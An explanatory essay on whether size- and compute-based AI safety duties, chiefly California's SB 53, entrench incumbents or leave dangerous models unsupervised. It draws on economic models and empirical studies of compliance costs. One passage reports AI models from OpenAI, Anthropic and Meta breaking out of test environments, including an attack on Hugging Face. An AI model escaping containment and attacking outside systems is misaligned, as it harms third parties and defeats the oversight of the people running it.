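# Whether proportionate AI safety obligations entrench incumbents or protect safety

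## What proportionate obligations are and why they are disputed

Many AI safety laws put heavier duties on large developers than on small ones. One example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Suppose two companies each train a general-purpose AI model with the same number of arithmetic operations, above the law's cutoff of 10^26 for a "frontier model". One company had revenue of $600 million last year and the other had $400 million. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires both companies to publish basic facts about their models when they release them and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Only the company with $600 million in revenue must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it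 every year, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of the model. The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation also applies only to that company.

A company with $400 million in revenue and one with more than $500 million could build equally dangerous models, but California's SB 53 treats them differently because it sets a threshold at $500 million. The legislature's findings justify the threshold as a way to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", yet the $400 million company in this example is not behind the frontier. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still lists the choice of which companies to cover as an open question a year after SB 53 passed. Some critics of such thresholds argue that safety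 duties shield established firms from competition, while others argue that exemptions let developers release dangerous systems without oversight.

### Thresholds, tiers and exemptions

A proportionate obligation is a legal duty whose weight depends on the size of the developer or the risk of its system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested when he vetoed an earlier bill, sets two conditions for proportionality: the burden should match the risk, and the organisation should have the resources to comply. These conditions can conflict when a company with little money builds a dangerous system, and much of the dispute is about what the law should do in that case.

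Lawmakers usually make duties proportionate by setting a threshold, which is a value, such as an amount of revenue, above which a duty applies. An exemption releases firms or products below the threshold from the duty. Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are generally exempt from its record-keeping rules. Where a law has several thresholds, the firms between two of them form a tier and owe the same duties. SB 53's middle tier, for example, includes a company that is above the threshold for models but, with $400 million in revenue, below the threshold for revenue.

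US laws and bills usually define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP), a measure called training compute. SB 53 counts operations from the first training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. The definition applies whether the developer keeps the model on its own servers or releases it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

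### Fixed and variable costs

Whether a duty weighs more on small firms depends on the kind of cost it creates. Writing a safety framework is a fixed compliance cost, because the work is much the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Each additional user adds conversations to check for signs of misuse, so monitoring is a variable cost.

If the framework costs F, monitoring costs v per user, and the firm has n users, compliance costs F/n + v per user. Suppose F is $1 million and v is five cents. A firm with 100,000 users pays $10.05 per user, and a firm with 100 million users pays six cents, only because it spreads the cost of the framework over more users.

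Real duties often combine fixed and variable costs. A developer pays to report an incident only when one occurs, which Bommasani and colleagues count as an advantage of incident reporting over other rules. But the staff and software needed to detect incidents are largely a fixed cost. Fixed costs also differ between firms that face the same rule. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already writing frontier frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory. A newcomer that crosses the revenue threshold without a framework has to create one.

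### The claim that safety duties protect incumbents

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, and concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of that market's sales. The entrenchment claim is that safety duties help incumbents and raise concentration, even when everyone who wrote the rules meant well. Incumbents can spread the fixed cost of compliance over many customers, but an entrant has to find the money before it has customers, and some entrants will give up. The remaining firms face less competition and can afford to help write the next rules. They have reason to prefer rules that suit their own practices. This last step is called regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the firms they regulate rather than the public.

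AI may be an especially bad market in which to add such a cost. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes customers who find it expensive to leave a provider once they have built on its model, which gives the provider market power even before any regulation. Compliance costs can then reinforce that concentration. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers, reports that a few large organisations similarly dominate product testing, partly because they can spread the cost of laboratories and accreditations over many kinds of product. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the starkest version of the entrenchment claim, which is that a startup living on venture funding must choose between obeying the rules and surviving the competition.

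Safety rules may be a small obstacle to new firms compared with the cost of computing. Tran (2025) points out in *Governing Frontier AI* that a few well-funded firms control most access to large-scale compute. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A $1 million safety framework would add less than one per cent to that cost, which seems unlikely to determine who enters the market. The entrenchment claim is therefore weak for light duties on the largest training runs, but it gets stronger as the duties grow heavier or the threshold falls to cover firms that spend far less.

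Companies' lobbying does not settle much about whether proportionate obligations entrench incumbents. Tran lists OpenAI, Meta and Google among the opponents of SB 53, which would be odd if the law's main effect were to protect them. Then in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Either a wish to burden rivals or a recent serious accident could explain that request.

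### The claim that exemptions leave dangerous systems unsupervised

The opposing argument starts from the fact that harm depends on what a system can do and how people use it, neither of which is determined by a developer's revenue. Newsom (2024) made this argument in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, writing that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large models in the bill or more so, and that rules for only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, whose findings acknowledge that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be necessary.

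DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is a recurring example in this debate. Bommasani and colleagues cite it as proof that a small organisation can build a hugely influential and potentially risky model. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, noted that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is good evidence that models below the threshold can have weak safeguards, but not that these models could help kill fifty people, the scale of harm SB 53 is about. However, better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold will become more capable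 each year.

Exemptions may also cause regulated activity to move to firms that the rule does not cover, which economists call leakage. In a race model by Han and colleagues, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, careful developers bear a cost and careless ones move faster. If that holds in practice, an exemption lets the firms that qualify for it move faster. Open-weight release makes leakage harder to reverse, because a developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

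The best-known accidents so far, however, come from the largest developers. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. Small developers may have had fewer accidents, or they may have noticed fewer or told fewer people about them, and exempting them from safety obligations makes it harder to find out which.

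A threshold determines only which developers a law covers, and the duties it places on them may still be too weak to ensure supervision. According to Constantin, the OpenAI breakout triggered no disclosure duty under California's law, and the public knows of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites an older case from aviation, which has one of the strictest safety regimes of any industry. Boeing came to self-certify 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people.

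### Why both claims can be true

Both claims can be true. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal to supervise AI developers somewhat as governments supervise banks, lists among its own dangers an excessive burden on small developers, capture by incumbents, and the movement of development to places with less oversight.

A hypothetical example shows how a single revenue threshold affects both compliance costs and what the state learns about models. Suppose three developers have equally capable models and annual revenues of $50 million, $600 million and $20 billion, and the full set of duties would cost each of them $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for the smallest, less than 1% for the middle one and 0.025% for the largest. With a threshold at $500 million, the smallest developer avoids the cost, but the state learns little about its model. Lowering the threshold to $40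 million would give the state that information but cost the developer a tenth of its revenue. Raising it to $1 billion would save the middle developer less than 1% of its revenue, and the state would then learn little about two of the three models.

This choice is harder when compliance has a high fixed cost for firms near the threshold and many dangerous systems fall below it. A low threshold does little harm to competition if compliance is cheap, and a high threshold does little harm to safety if no system below it is dangerous.

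Lawmakers can also keep the threshold where it is and reduce the obligations on developers above it. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, the legislature dropped two of SB 1047's requirements from SB 53: annual third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. It also extended the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. These changes made it less burdensome to become a large developer, but they also reduced what outsiders can learn about the firms above the threshold.

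### Size, scale and measured danger

A rule can be proportionate to the size of the firm, the scale of the model, or the measured danger. All three have precedents outside AI. US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that can emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants. Whether a children's product meets the limit on lead depends on a laboratory test. In AI, the three differ in how early a developer can know which obligations apply to it and how easily anyone else can check.

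| Basis | Example | When the developer knows | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm size | Revenue above $500 million | Before training, from last year's accounts | Accountants and tax authorities |
| Model scale | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Before training, as an estimate | Whoever runs the data centre |
| Measured danger | A high score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | After training | Outside testers who can repeat the test |

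Firm size is the best indicator of whether a company can afford to meet an obligation, but probably the worst indicator of how dangerous its AI is. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using generic measures of company size to decide which companies AI rules should cover. By head count, even Anthropic and OpenAI could look small, while a huge company from another industry that was only experimenting with AI would be covered.

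Model scale tracks risk more closely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments would rather regulate capabilities directly, but use scale because people often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even after release. Compute is available as a proxy before training begins, but it is a rough one because it leaves out how widely people use the model and how much computing the model does when it answers. Bommasani and colleagues would use compute, if at all, as a simple first filter to identify developers who deserve closer scrutiny.

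A threshold based on measured danger best fits the purpose of a safety law, but it is the hardest to write into a statute. Experts do not yet agree on which tests to trust, and test results that arrive after training cannot trigger a duty that should have applied during training. Bommasani and colleagues also discuss a threshold based on impact, such as the number of users. This has a similar timing problem, and the developer of an open-weight model may never know how many people use the model.

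SB 53 imposes its full duties only on developers that pass both a company-size threshold and a model-scale threshold. This spares a huge company that is only experimenting, because it has no frontier model, but it also spares a small company with a dangerous model. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* reports a further worry, that firms will stay just below either threshold, a pattern economists call bunching. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* accepts the narrow scope, provided that California keeps updating its definition of the frontier as the firms entering the market become more capable. The statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

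### Banks, drugs and chemicals

AI laws are too new to show how such lines affect a market over decades. Three older industries have a longer record, and each resembles AI in a different way.

Bank regulation uses thresholds based on firm size. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Banking resembles AI in that one firm's failure can hurt many people who never dealt with it. The comparison is weaker on size, because a bank's danger to others tends to grow with its balance sheet, while a small AI developer can release a model that people use worldwide.

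A drug company must show that a product is safe and effective before selling it, and clinical trials cost a great deal however well the drug later sells. An AI developer would face a similar expense if the law required extensive testing before each release. However, developers revise their models constantly, whereas a drug does not change after approval.

Chemical rules often depend on quantity. The European Union's REACH regulation requires manufacturers to provide more safety data as their yearly tonnage of a substance rises. Tonnage serves roughly the same purpose as training compute in AI. Officials can measure it early and cheaply, and use it as a proxy for a danger that is expensive to test. It also fails in a similar way, because a small quantity of one substance can be more toxic than a large quantity of another.

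## How a fixed compliance cost changes the number and size of firms

A firm that pays a fixed compliance cost of F and produces q units has an average compliance cost of F/q, which falls as output grows. However, F does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so a rise in F, unlike a tax on each sale, gives a firm already in the market no immediate reason to raise its price.

F does change the number of customers a firm needs to break even. A firm that earns a margin of m on each customer needs F/m customers just to pay for compliance. At a margin of $10 a year, a safety framework that costs $1 million a year uses up the margin from 100,000 customers. A company with 100 million customers can easily afford that, but one with 50,000 would need outside money even if it had no other fixed costs. A fixed compliance cost therefore affects competition mainly by changing which firms enter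 or leave a market.

### Free entry in a circular market

In 1979 the economist Steven Salop published a model of how many firms a market can support. In the model, L customers are evenly spaced around a circle of circumference 1, where each point represents a different taste. N firms are also evenly spaced around the circle. Buying from a firm at distance x is as bad for a customer as paying tx more, because the product does not quite suit them, so t measures how much a poor match matters to customers. Each firm pays c for every customer it serves and a fixed cost F to be in the market at all. F now includes research and equipment as well as compliance.

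Neighbouring firms are 1/N apart. If one firm charges P and its neighbours charge p, a customer at distance x from that firm is indifferent when P + tx = p + t(1/N − x). Solving for x gives 1/(2N) + (p − P)/(2t). The firm attracts everyone up to that distance on both sides, so it serves L/N + L(p − P)/t customers.

If a firm raises its price P by a dollar, it earns an extra dollar from each of its roughly L/N customers but loses L/t customers, each worth P − c. At the best price, the gain equals the loss. Because the firms are alike, they choose the same price, p = c + t/N.

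Each firm then earns a margin of t/N on L/N customers, or tL/N² in total. New firms enter while this exceeds F and stop when tL/N² = F. The number of firms is therefore N = √(tL/F).

A higher fixed cost F leaves fewer firms, each with more customers and a higher margin per customer. Customers end up paying for compliance, but only because some firms have left. The number of firms is inversely proportional to the square root of F, so a 1% rise in F removes only about 0.5% of them. The effect is this small because each departure gives the remaining firms both more customers and a higher margin on each, so a few departures restore profitability.

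Suppose tL is $2 billion and the entry cost is $20 million. The formula gives ten firms. A rule that adds $10 million to the entry cost cuts the number to 8.2, a fall of 18%. If the entry cost had been $1 billion, the same $10 million would cut the number of firms by only 0.5%.

| Entry cost before the rule | Entry cost after the rule | Fall in number of firms | Rise in customers per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
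| $20 million | $30 million | 18% | 22% |
| $100 million | $110 million | 5% | 5% |
| $1 billion | $1.01 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A fixed compliance cost removes more firms when it is large relative to what they already have to spend to enter. At SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in training costs, a $1 million safety framework would remove about 0.5% of developers. For developers who adapt an existing model at a total cost of $1 million, the same framework would double the cost of entry and remove 29% of them. The risk to competition is therefore greatest among small, specialised developers, whom most thresholds exempt.

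The formula describes where a market eventually settles. A firm that has already paid to train a model cannot get that money back by leaving, so it stays as long as its revenue covers its remaining costs. A potential entrant can still decide not to spend the money. A new duty may therefore discourage new firms in its early years without closing many existing ones.

Losing some firms does not always make a market less efficient. In Salop's model, free entry produces twice as many firms as would minimise the combined cost of entry and poor matches between customers and products, because each entrant gains partly by taking customers from others. A costly rule still leaves customers worse off, because they pay higher prices, unless it brings a safety benefit worth more to them than what they lose. The model does not include that benefit.

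### Markets that stay concentrated without regulation

In Salop's model, a market that doubles in size has room for 41% more firms. Many large markets have not developed that way, and John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Firms choose some of these costs themselves, mainly advertising and research. If such spending wins customers from rivals, it is more worthwhile in a larger market, and competing firms keep raising it. Economists call these endogenous sunk costs because they result from competition.

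Salop's formula gives a simplified version of Sutton's result, though it is not Sutton's model. Suppose rivalry makes each firm's spending rise in proportion to the number of customers, so that F = sL for some constant s. Then N = √(tL/sL) = √(t/s), which does not depend on the size of the market. A market with ten times as many customers has the same number of firms, each spending ten times as much. Sutton studied 20 food and drink industries in six countries and found that where firms advertised heavily, concentration stayed high even in large markets.

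Frontier AI seems to fit this pattern. A better model can win customers from rivals, and a larger market can justify a more expensive training run. If so, a few firms would probably dominate frontier AI even without a safety law, and their dominance after a law passes would be poor evidence that the law caused it. A fixed compliance cost also matters less as the cost of entry rises. A $10 million compliance cost adds 10% to an entry cost of $100 million, but only 1% to an entry cost of $1 billion.

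### How a rule can raise a large firm's profit

The firms in Salop's model are identical and earn no profit before or after a rule, so the model cannot explain why a large firm might welcome one. George Stigler offered an explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Governments can do things for an industry that the industry cannot do for itself, such as keeping new firms out. A few firms each stand to gain a lot, while many customers each lose a little, so the firms lobby harder. Stigler concluded that industries often obtain regulation because they want it.

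Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that firms in the same industry can disagree about a rule because a dominant firm can gain from one that raises its own costs, if it also raises rivals' costs enough to push up the market price. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge for its current output rises by more than its average cost does. Its rivals can stay in business, as long as they produce less. Unlike in a price war, the dominant firm does not have to sell at a loss and hope to recover the money later.

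Macedoni and Weinberger, writing in the Stigler Center's ProMarket, summarise a more recent model in which firms differ in profitability. A new fixed cost reduces every firm's profit, but it also forces the least profitable firms to close, and the survivors take over their customers. For large firms, the gain from weaker competition can exceed the fixed cost.

Suppose a market yields $100 million a year in margins. One large firm earns $60 million of this and eight small firms earn $5 million each. Each small firm has $3 million in fixed costs, leaving a profit of $2 million. A new rule then costs every firm $4 million a year. All eight small firms now lose money, and some close. If their customers spread across the remaining firms in proportion to size, closures stop after six. The two remaining small firms then earn about $7.1 million each, just enough to cover their $7 million in fixed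 costs. The large firm's margin rises from $60 million to nearly $86 million, so after paying for compliance it is almost $22 million better off.

The large firm would gain less if customers stopped buying or new firms entered, and this example assumes that neither happens. If the rule exempted the eight small firms, none of them would close and the large firm would lose $4 million. A large firm that wants to use regulation against its rivals should therefore prefer a uniform rule to a proportionate one.

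Evidence on lobbying is mostly consistent with the model. Macedoni and Weinberger used machine learning to classify more than 20,000 US lobbying reports by whether the firm wanted stricter or looser rules. Firms at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support strict rules than firms at the 25th percentile with the same capital. As the model predicts, the link between sales and support was strongest in concentrated industries and in those where compliance costs are mostly fixed. Their best-known example is the 2009 US law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the bill, while smaller cigarette makers opposed it. However, among firms of similar size, those with a lot of specialised equipment tended to oppose regulation, because they would have to refit it.

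Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, studied companies' public comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2018. Large firms opposed a rule with a probability of 64.5% when it spared small firms, and supported it with a probability of 81% when it covered small firms as well. The theory therefore predicts that OpenAI, Meta and Google would oppose a tiered law like SB 53, as they did. Their opposition does not show how they would respond to a uniform law.

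### What firms of different sizes spend

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) found that the smallest firms do not spend the largest share of their budgets on compliance, as they would if compliance costs were entirely fixed and every rule applied to every firm. They classed 829 of the 19,636 tasks in a database of US workers' tasks as related to regulation, and used this to estimate how much of each occupation's time goes to compliance. Compliance officers, for example, spend about 34% of their hours directly on it. They then combined these estimates with wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014.

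The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance by the narrowest definition and 3.33% by the broadest, which includes tax compliance. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell. For firms near that size, the share was about 47% greater than for the smallest firms and 18% greater than for the largest.

F/q predicts the fall beyond 500 employees. Larger firms also relied more on specialists, whose share of compliance spending was almost three times as high at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50. F/q does not explain the rise up to 500 employees, which could occur because the law exempts small firms from many duties or because inspectors leave them alone. To distinguish these explanations, Trebbi and colleagues separated tasks on which firms spent more after new requirements from tasks on which they spent more after agencies hired more regulatory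 staff. The first group accounted for 97% of the gap between the smallest firms and those with about 500 employees. This suggests that exemptions already offset much of the disadvantage that fixed costs would otherwise create for small US firms.

The hump appears among firms in the same industry, state and year, and also when the same firm changes size, so differences between industries probably don't explain it. But the data cover only existing firms, so they leave out entrepreneurs who gave up on starting one because of the rules. The measure also leaves out the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, and payments to outside lawyers and accountants. In industry surveys, outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but small firms probably depend on them more, so the measure may understate what small firms pay.

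### What happens when compliance costs rise

Singla tested whether regulation changes the size of firms, which spending shares do not show, using the cost estimates that US agencies publish for major rules on matters such as pollution and workplace safety. Exact annual costs were available for 400 of the 3,035 rules studied. Singla trained a language-processing model on the documents for those 400 to extract costs from the rest, and used a separate model to identify the industries each rule covered. By this measure, the yearly cost of federal regulation rose by almost $1 trillion between 1970 and 2018. Trebbi and colleagues' highest estimate, for 2014, is $289 billion, but they counted what firms paid for labour and equipment, whereas Singla added up what agencies expected firms to pay.

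Singla then compared large and small workplaces in the same industry, state and year, using differences in when costs rose across industries. When regulatory costs doubled, employment rose by 1.4% at large workplaces and fell by 1.5% at small ones. In a finer breakdown, workplaces with fewer than 100 employees shrank, those with more than 1,000 grew, and those in between showed no detectable change.

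This is the best causal evidence among the cross-industry studies. Large and small workplaces followed similar trends before big increases in cost, which makes it less likely that technology or imports were already causing them to diverge. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration. The measure of cost is weaker. Singla divided each rule's total cost equally among the workplaces it covered, so a small workshop is assigned the same cost as a huge factory. This method partly produces the paper's finding that costs average $9,093 per employee at small firms and $5,246 at large ones.

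Singla also estimates that regulation explains about 31% of the rise in US industrial concentration and 37% of the rise in markups (prices relative to costs) among the top tenth of firms by sales. These figures are much less certain than the employment results, because Singla applies a relationship found in comparisons within industries to decades of growth in costs across the economy and assumes that it stays the same at that scale.

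*Regulation, entrepreneurship, and firm size* (Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, 2022) found less difference between large and small firms. It measured regulation by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules and matching the rules to industries from 1998 to 2015. When an industry's restrictions grew by 10%, its number of firms fell by about 0.5%, and the fall was similar for firms above and below 500 employees. An earlier summary of this work reported no similar change among large firms, so anyone who relies on it will overstate the case for entrenchment.

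Chambers and colleagues also found that a 10% increase in restrictions was associated with a 0.6% fall in employment at small firms and a 0.5% fall at large ones. They concluded that only small firms lost jobs, as only the estimate for small firms was statistically significant. But the two estimates are almost the same, and the one for large firms is less precise, so they give little reason to think that small firms suffered more. Better evidence of an unequal burden is that two consecutive years of fast regulatory growth were associated with 1.4% fewer small firms and no clear change in the number of large ones.

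Counting words is a crude way to measure cost, since a rule that requires a form may contain as many "musts" as a rule that requires a new factory. An economist who had used this method in a 2017 study with Diana Thomas wrote in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Economist Writing Every Day) that using Singla's published costs was a better approach. The method has also produced conflicting results. Bailey and Thomas found that regulation reduced the number of new firms, while Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), using the same kind of data, found no link with start-up rates. Chambers and Guo (2018), in *Employment and Output Effects of Federal Regulations on Small Business*, attribute the conflict to different definitions of firm creation and hiring.

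Chambers and Guo estimated that a 10% increase in regulation reduces small firms' share of an industry's employment by nearly 0.7% and their share of output by nearly 1.5%. Later estimates from Chambers and colleagues imply that the employment share falls by only about 0.05%, because large firms lose jobs at almost the same rate as small ones. Chambers and Guo's theoretical model includes fixed set-up costs, but it represents extra regulation as an increase in monopoly power. It therefore assumes that regulation increases market power and can't be used to test whether it does.

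### Whether new firms still enter profitable markets

If entry is easy, high profits should attract new firms. *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration*, Thomas Philippon's article for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a test of this based on Tobin's q, the ratio of firms' market value to the book value of their assets. A high q means that investors expect large profits relative to the cost of entering. From the 1960s to the late 1990s, the number of firms grew faster in US industries where q was high. Since then the link has weakened, which Philippon and Germán Gutiérrez call the failure of free entry.

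In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian US think tank, Gutiérrez and Philippon report that they tested several explanations and found strong support for regulation but little or none for technology or financing problems. They also found no broad increase in returns to scale, which would have given large firms a growing cost advantage for reasons unrelated to rules. However, they acknowledge that the state of an industry can also influence its rules. For instance, dominant firms might lobby for barriers after competition has already weakened.

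*Entry Costs and the Macroeconomy* (Gutiérrez, Jones and Philippon, 2019) estimates that higher entry costs have reduced US consumption by 5% to 10% by weakening competition. This estimate does not isolate the harm from regulation, because the changes in entry costs that the paper infers from its model track mergers and acquisitions as well as entry rules.

### Why the studies disagree about mid-sized firms

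Trebbi and colleagues found that firms with about 500 employees bear the heaviest compliance costs relative to their wages. Singla found that workplaces of roughly that size neither grew nor shrank when costs rose. The two results are compatible if mid-sized firms pay more for a new rule but also gain customers from smaller rivals that close. At some size the gain offsets the cost, so employment stays the same.

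Differences in measurement probably matter too. Singla assigns every covered workplace the same compliance cost, so the data cannot show mid-sized firms paying more than small ones under the same rule. Singla's main employment data also treat each workplace separately, so a 50-person branch of a national company counts as small even if headquarters handles its compliance. Chambers and colleagues group firms with two employees and firms with 499 together in most of their tests, so those tests cannot detect a peak near 500 employees.

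All three studies sort firms by number of employees, which makes them harder to apply to AI. A developer with 500 staff would be at the peak of Trebbi and colleagues' curve. But if it spent ten times as much on computing as on wages, a compliance bill equal to 2% of its wages would be less than 0.2% of its total costs.

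## When exempting small firms is efficient and what cutoffs do to behaviour

Exempting small firms from a rule is efficient if it saves more in compliance costs than it allows in harm to the public.

### The break-even size

In *Does Size Matter?* (2004), Bradford compares a rule's cost with the value of the harm it prevents. For a firm with output q, the rule costs a fixed amount F plus c per unit, or F + cq, and prevents harm worth b per unit, or bq. The rule is worth applying when bq exceeds F + cq. If b is greater than c, this happens when q exceeds F/(b − c), and firms below that size should be exempt. Otherwise, the rule is not worth applying to any firm.

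In 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a rule to reduce toxic fumes from the resins and solvents that boat builders use. *Measuring the Impact of Regulation on Small Firms* (Dole, 2001) puts the cost at roughly $5,126 a year for each builder plus $11 for each small sailboat. Suppose the cleaner air is worth $61 per boat. The benefit then equals the cost for a builder that makes 5,126/(61 − 11), or about 103, boats a year.

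Exempting small firms can improve a rule even when applying it to every firm would do more good than harm. In a hypothetical industry, one builder makes 1,000 boats a year and ten others make 20 each. Covering the large builder yields a net benefit of $44,874, while covering each small builder produces a net loss of $4,126. A rule that covers all eleven still has a net benefit of $3,614, but exempting the ten small builders raises that to $44,874.

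Exemptions have their own costs, which Bradford calls transaction costs. Officials have to write the exemption and check that firms qualify, and firms have to work out whether they do. If these costs exceeded $41,260 a year in the boat example, the uniform rule would be better.

Brock and Evans (1985) made an earlier case for tiers in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*. In their model, regulators tax harmful output, and collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. They found that when large firms can comply at a lower cost per unit, lighter rules for small firms can sometimes make some people better off and nobody worse off. But according to Bradford, they also warned that tiers keep inefficient small firms in business and encourage larger ones to shrink.

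A small firm's inability to afford compliance does not by itself justify an exemption. If society would lose less from the firm's closure than from the harm the firm causes, the efficient choice is to apply the rule and let the firm close. Mergers can also change the answer. In one of Bradford's examples, five small firms would each pay 100 to prevent harm worth 90, so exempting them looks efficient. If they merged, the combined firm would pay 350 to prevent harm worth 450. After a merger cost of 50, applying the rule would produce a net benefit of 50. Bradford counts any loss of competition as part of the merger cost, and in a market with few firms that loss could easily exceed 50.

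### When harm does not grow with the firm

Bradford concludes that, before transaction costs, some exemption is efficient for any rule with a fixed cost. This assumes that preventable harm shrinks to zero as a firm does. The legal scholar Richard Pierce had objected that small firms cause more than their share of the harm that rules are meant to prevent. Bradford replies that this would lower the break-even size but not eliminate it, because a firm that makes almost nothing still causes almost no harm but must pay the full fixed cost, F.

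The assumption suits boat builders, whose fumes come from making boats. It suits AI less well, because one capable model could cause a disaster even if its developer had few customers. Suppose a rule prevents harm worth a at every firm, plus b per unit of output. The break-even size becomes (F − a)/(b − c). As a rises towards F, the efficient exemption shrinks, and once a exceeds F, no firm should be exempt, provided b is still greater than c.

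If harm depends only on what a product can do, b is zero and the net benefit of covering a firm is a − F − cq, which falls as the firm grows. When two developers have equally dangerous models, regulating the smaller one therefore has the greater net benefit, because the rule prevents the same harm at a lower cost.

In a hypothetical example, a rule costs each of four AI developers $1 million a year plus five cents per user. Two developers have highly capable models, and the rule cuts each one's yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by two percentage points, which is worth $20 million. The other two have weaker models, and the rule cuts each one's chance by only 0.05 points, which is worth $500,000.

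| Developer | Users | Harm prevented per year | Cost of the rule | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, capable model | 100 million | $20 million | $6 million | $14 million |
| Small, capable model | 1 million | $20 million | $1.05 million | $18.95 million |
| Large, weaker model | 100 million | $0.5 million | $6 million | −$5.5 million |
| Small, weaker model | 1 million | $0.5 million | $1.05 million | −$0.55 million |

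A cutoff at 10 million users covers only the two large developers, for a total net benefit of $8.5 million. It exempts the developer most worth regulating and covers the one least worth regulating. Covering all four would be worth $26.9 million, so in this example the size cutoff is worse than no exemption. Covering only the two with capable models would be worth $32.95 million.

Real AI harms probably fall between the two cases. Harm from fraud and bad medical advice grows with the number of users, but helping even one user build a weapon could be disastrous. Bradford advises measuring a firm's size by whatever increases the benefit of a rule, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or tonnes emitted for a pollution rule. A proxy such as sales is acceptable if it closely tracks the harm. By that standard, revenue is a reasonable basis for exempting AI developers from rules on consumer fraud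 but a poor one for rules on catastrophic risk.

### When firms can change their output

The break-even formula treats each firm's output as fixed. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, lets firms choose their output after seeing the cutoff. In this model, harm grows with output, and the rule reduces the harm from each unit but doesn't eliminate it. The government can observe a firm's output but not its efficiency, whereas Brock and Evans assumed it could observe both.

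Kaplow finds that a firm that shrinks to escape a rule can leave society better off. For example, a firm might earn the same profit from 200 units under the rule as from 100 units without it, so only the harm to others matters. If each regulated unit does $1 of harm, the 200 units do $200 of harm. Shrinking raises the total to $300 if each unregulated unit does $3 of harm, but cuts it to $150 if each does $1.50. A developer that halves its number of users to escape a rule does not reduce harm in this way if the danger lies in what its model can do.

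In Kaplow's model, the best cutoff can be zero, meaning no firm is exempt, however high compliance costs are. An exemption lets some firms operate that would have closed or never opened under the rule. The least efficient of these firms earn almost no profit, so their output adds little value while causing the full unregulated harm. If that harm is large enough, keeping them out is worth more than the compliance costs an exemption would save.

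### Staying below, splitting and leakage

Firms bunch just below a cutoff because crossing it brings a sudden cost. Suppose a duty costs $1 million a year and applies to firms with revenue above $500 million, and each extra dollar of revenue brings ten cents of profit. A firm that could grow to $505 million would gain $500,000 in profit but pay $1 million for the duty, so it stays at $500 million. Only firms that can grow past $510 million gain by crossing.

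How a firm stays below a cutoff depends on what the law measures. If the law counts employees, the firm can buy more machines or ask its staff to work longer hours. If it counts revenue, the firm can delay sales. Some of these responses reduce the firm's output, while others only change how the firm produces it.

Instead of growing to 50 employees, a firm can also split into two companies of 25 with the same owner. The owner then has to keep two sets of accounts and may lose some control over the business. Lawmakers can discourage splitting by counting affiliated companies together, as California's SB 53 does for revenue.

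Leakage can occur even if no firm changes its size to avoid a rule. Say an industry makes 100 products that each cause 10 units of pollution, and a rule cuts this to 4 at the plants it covers. If all production stays at those plants, pollution falls from 1,000 to 400. If production of 30 products moves to exempt plants that still cause 10 units per product, total pollution is 580. If the exempt plants are old and cause 25 units per product, the total is 1,030, more than with no rule.

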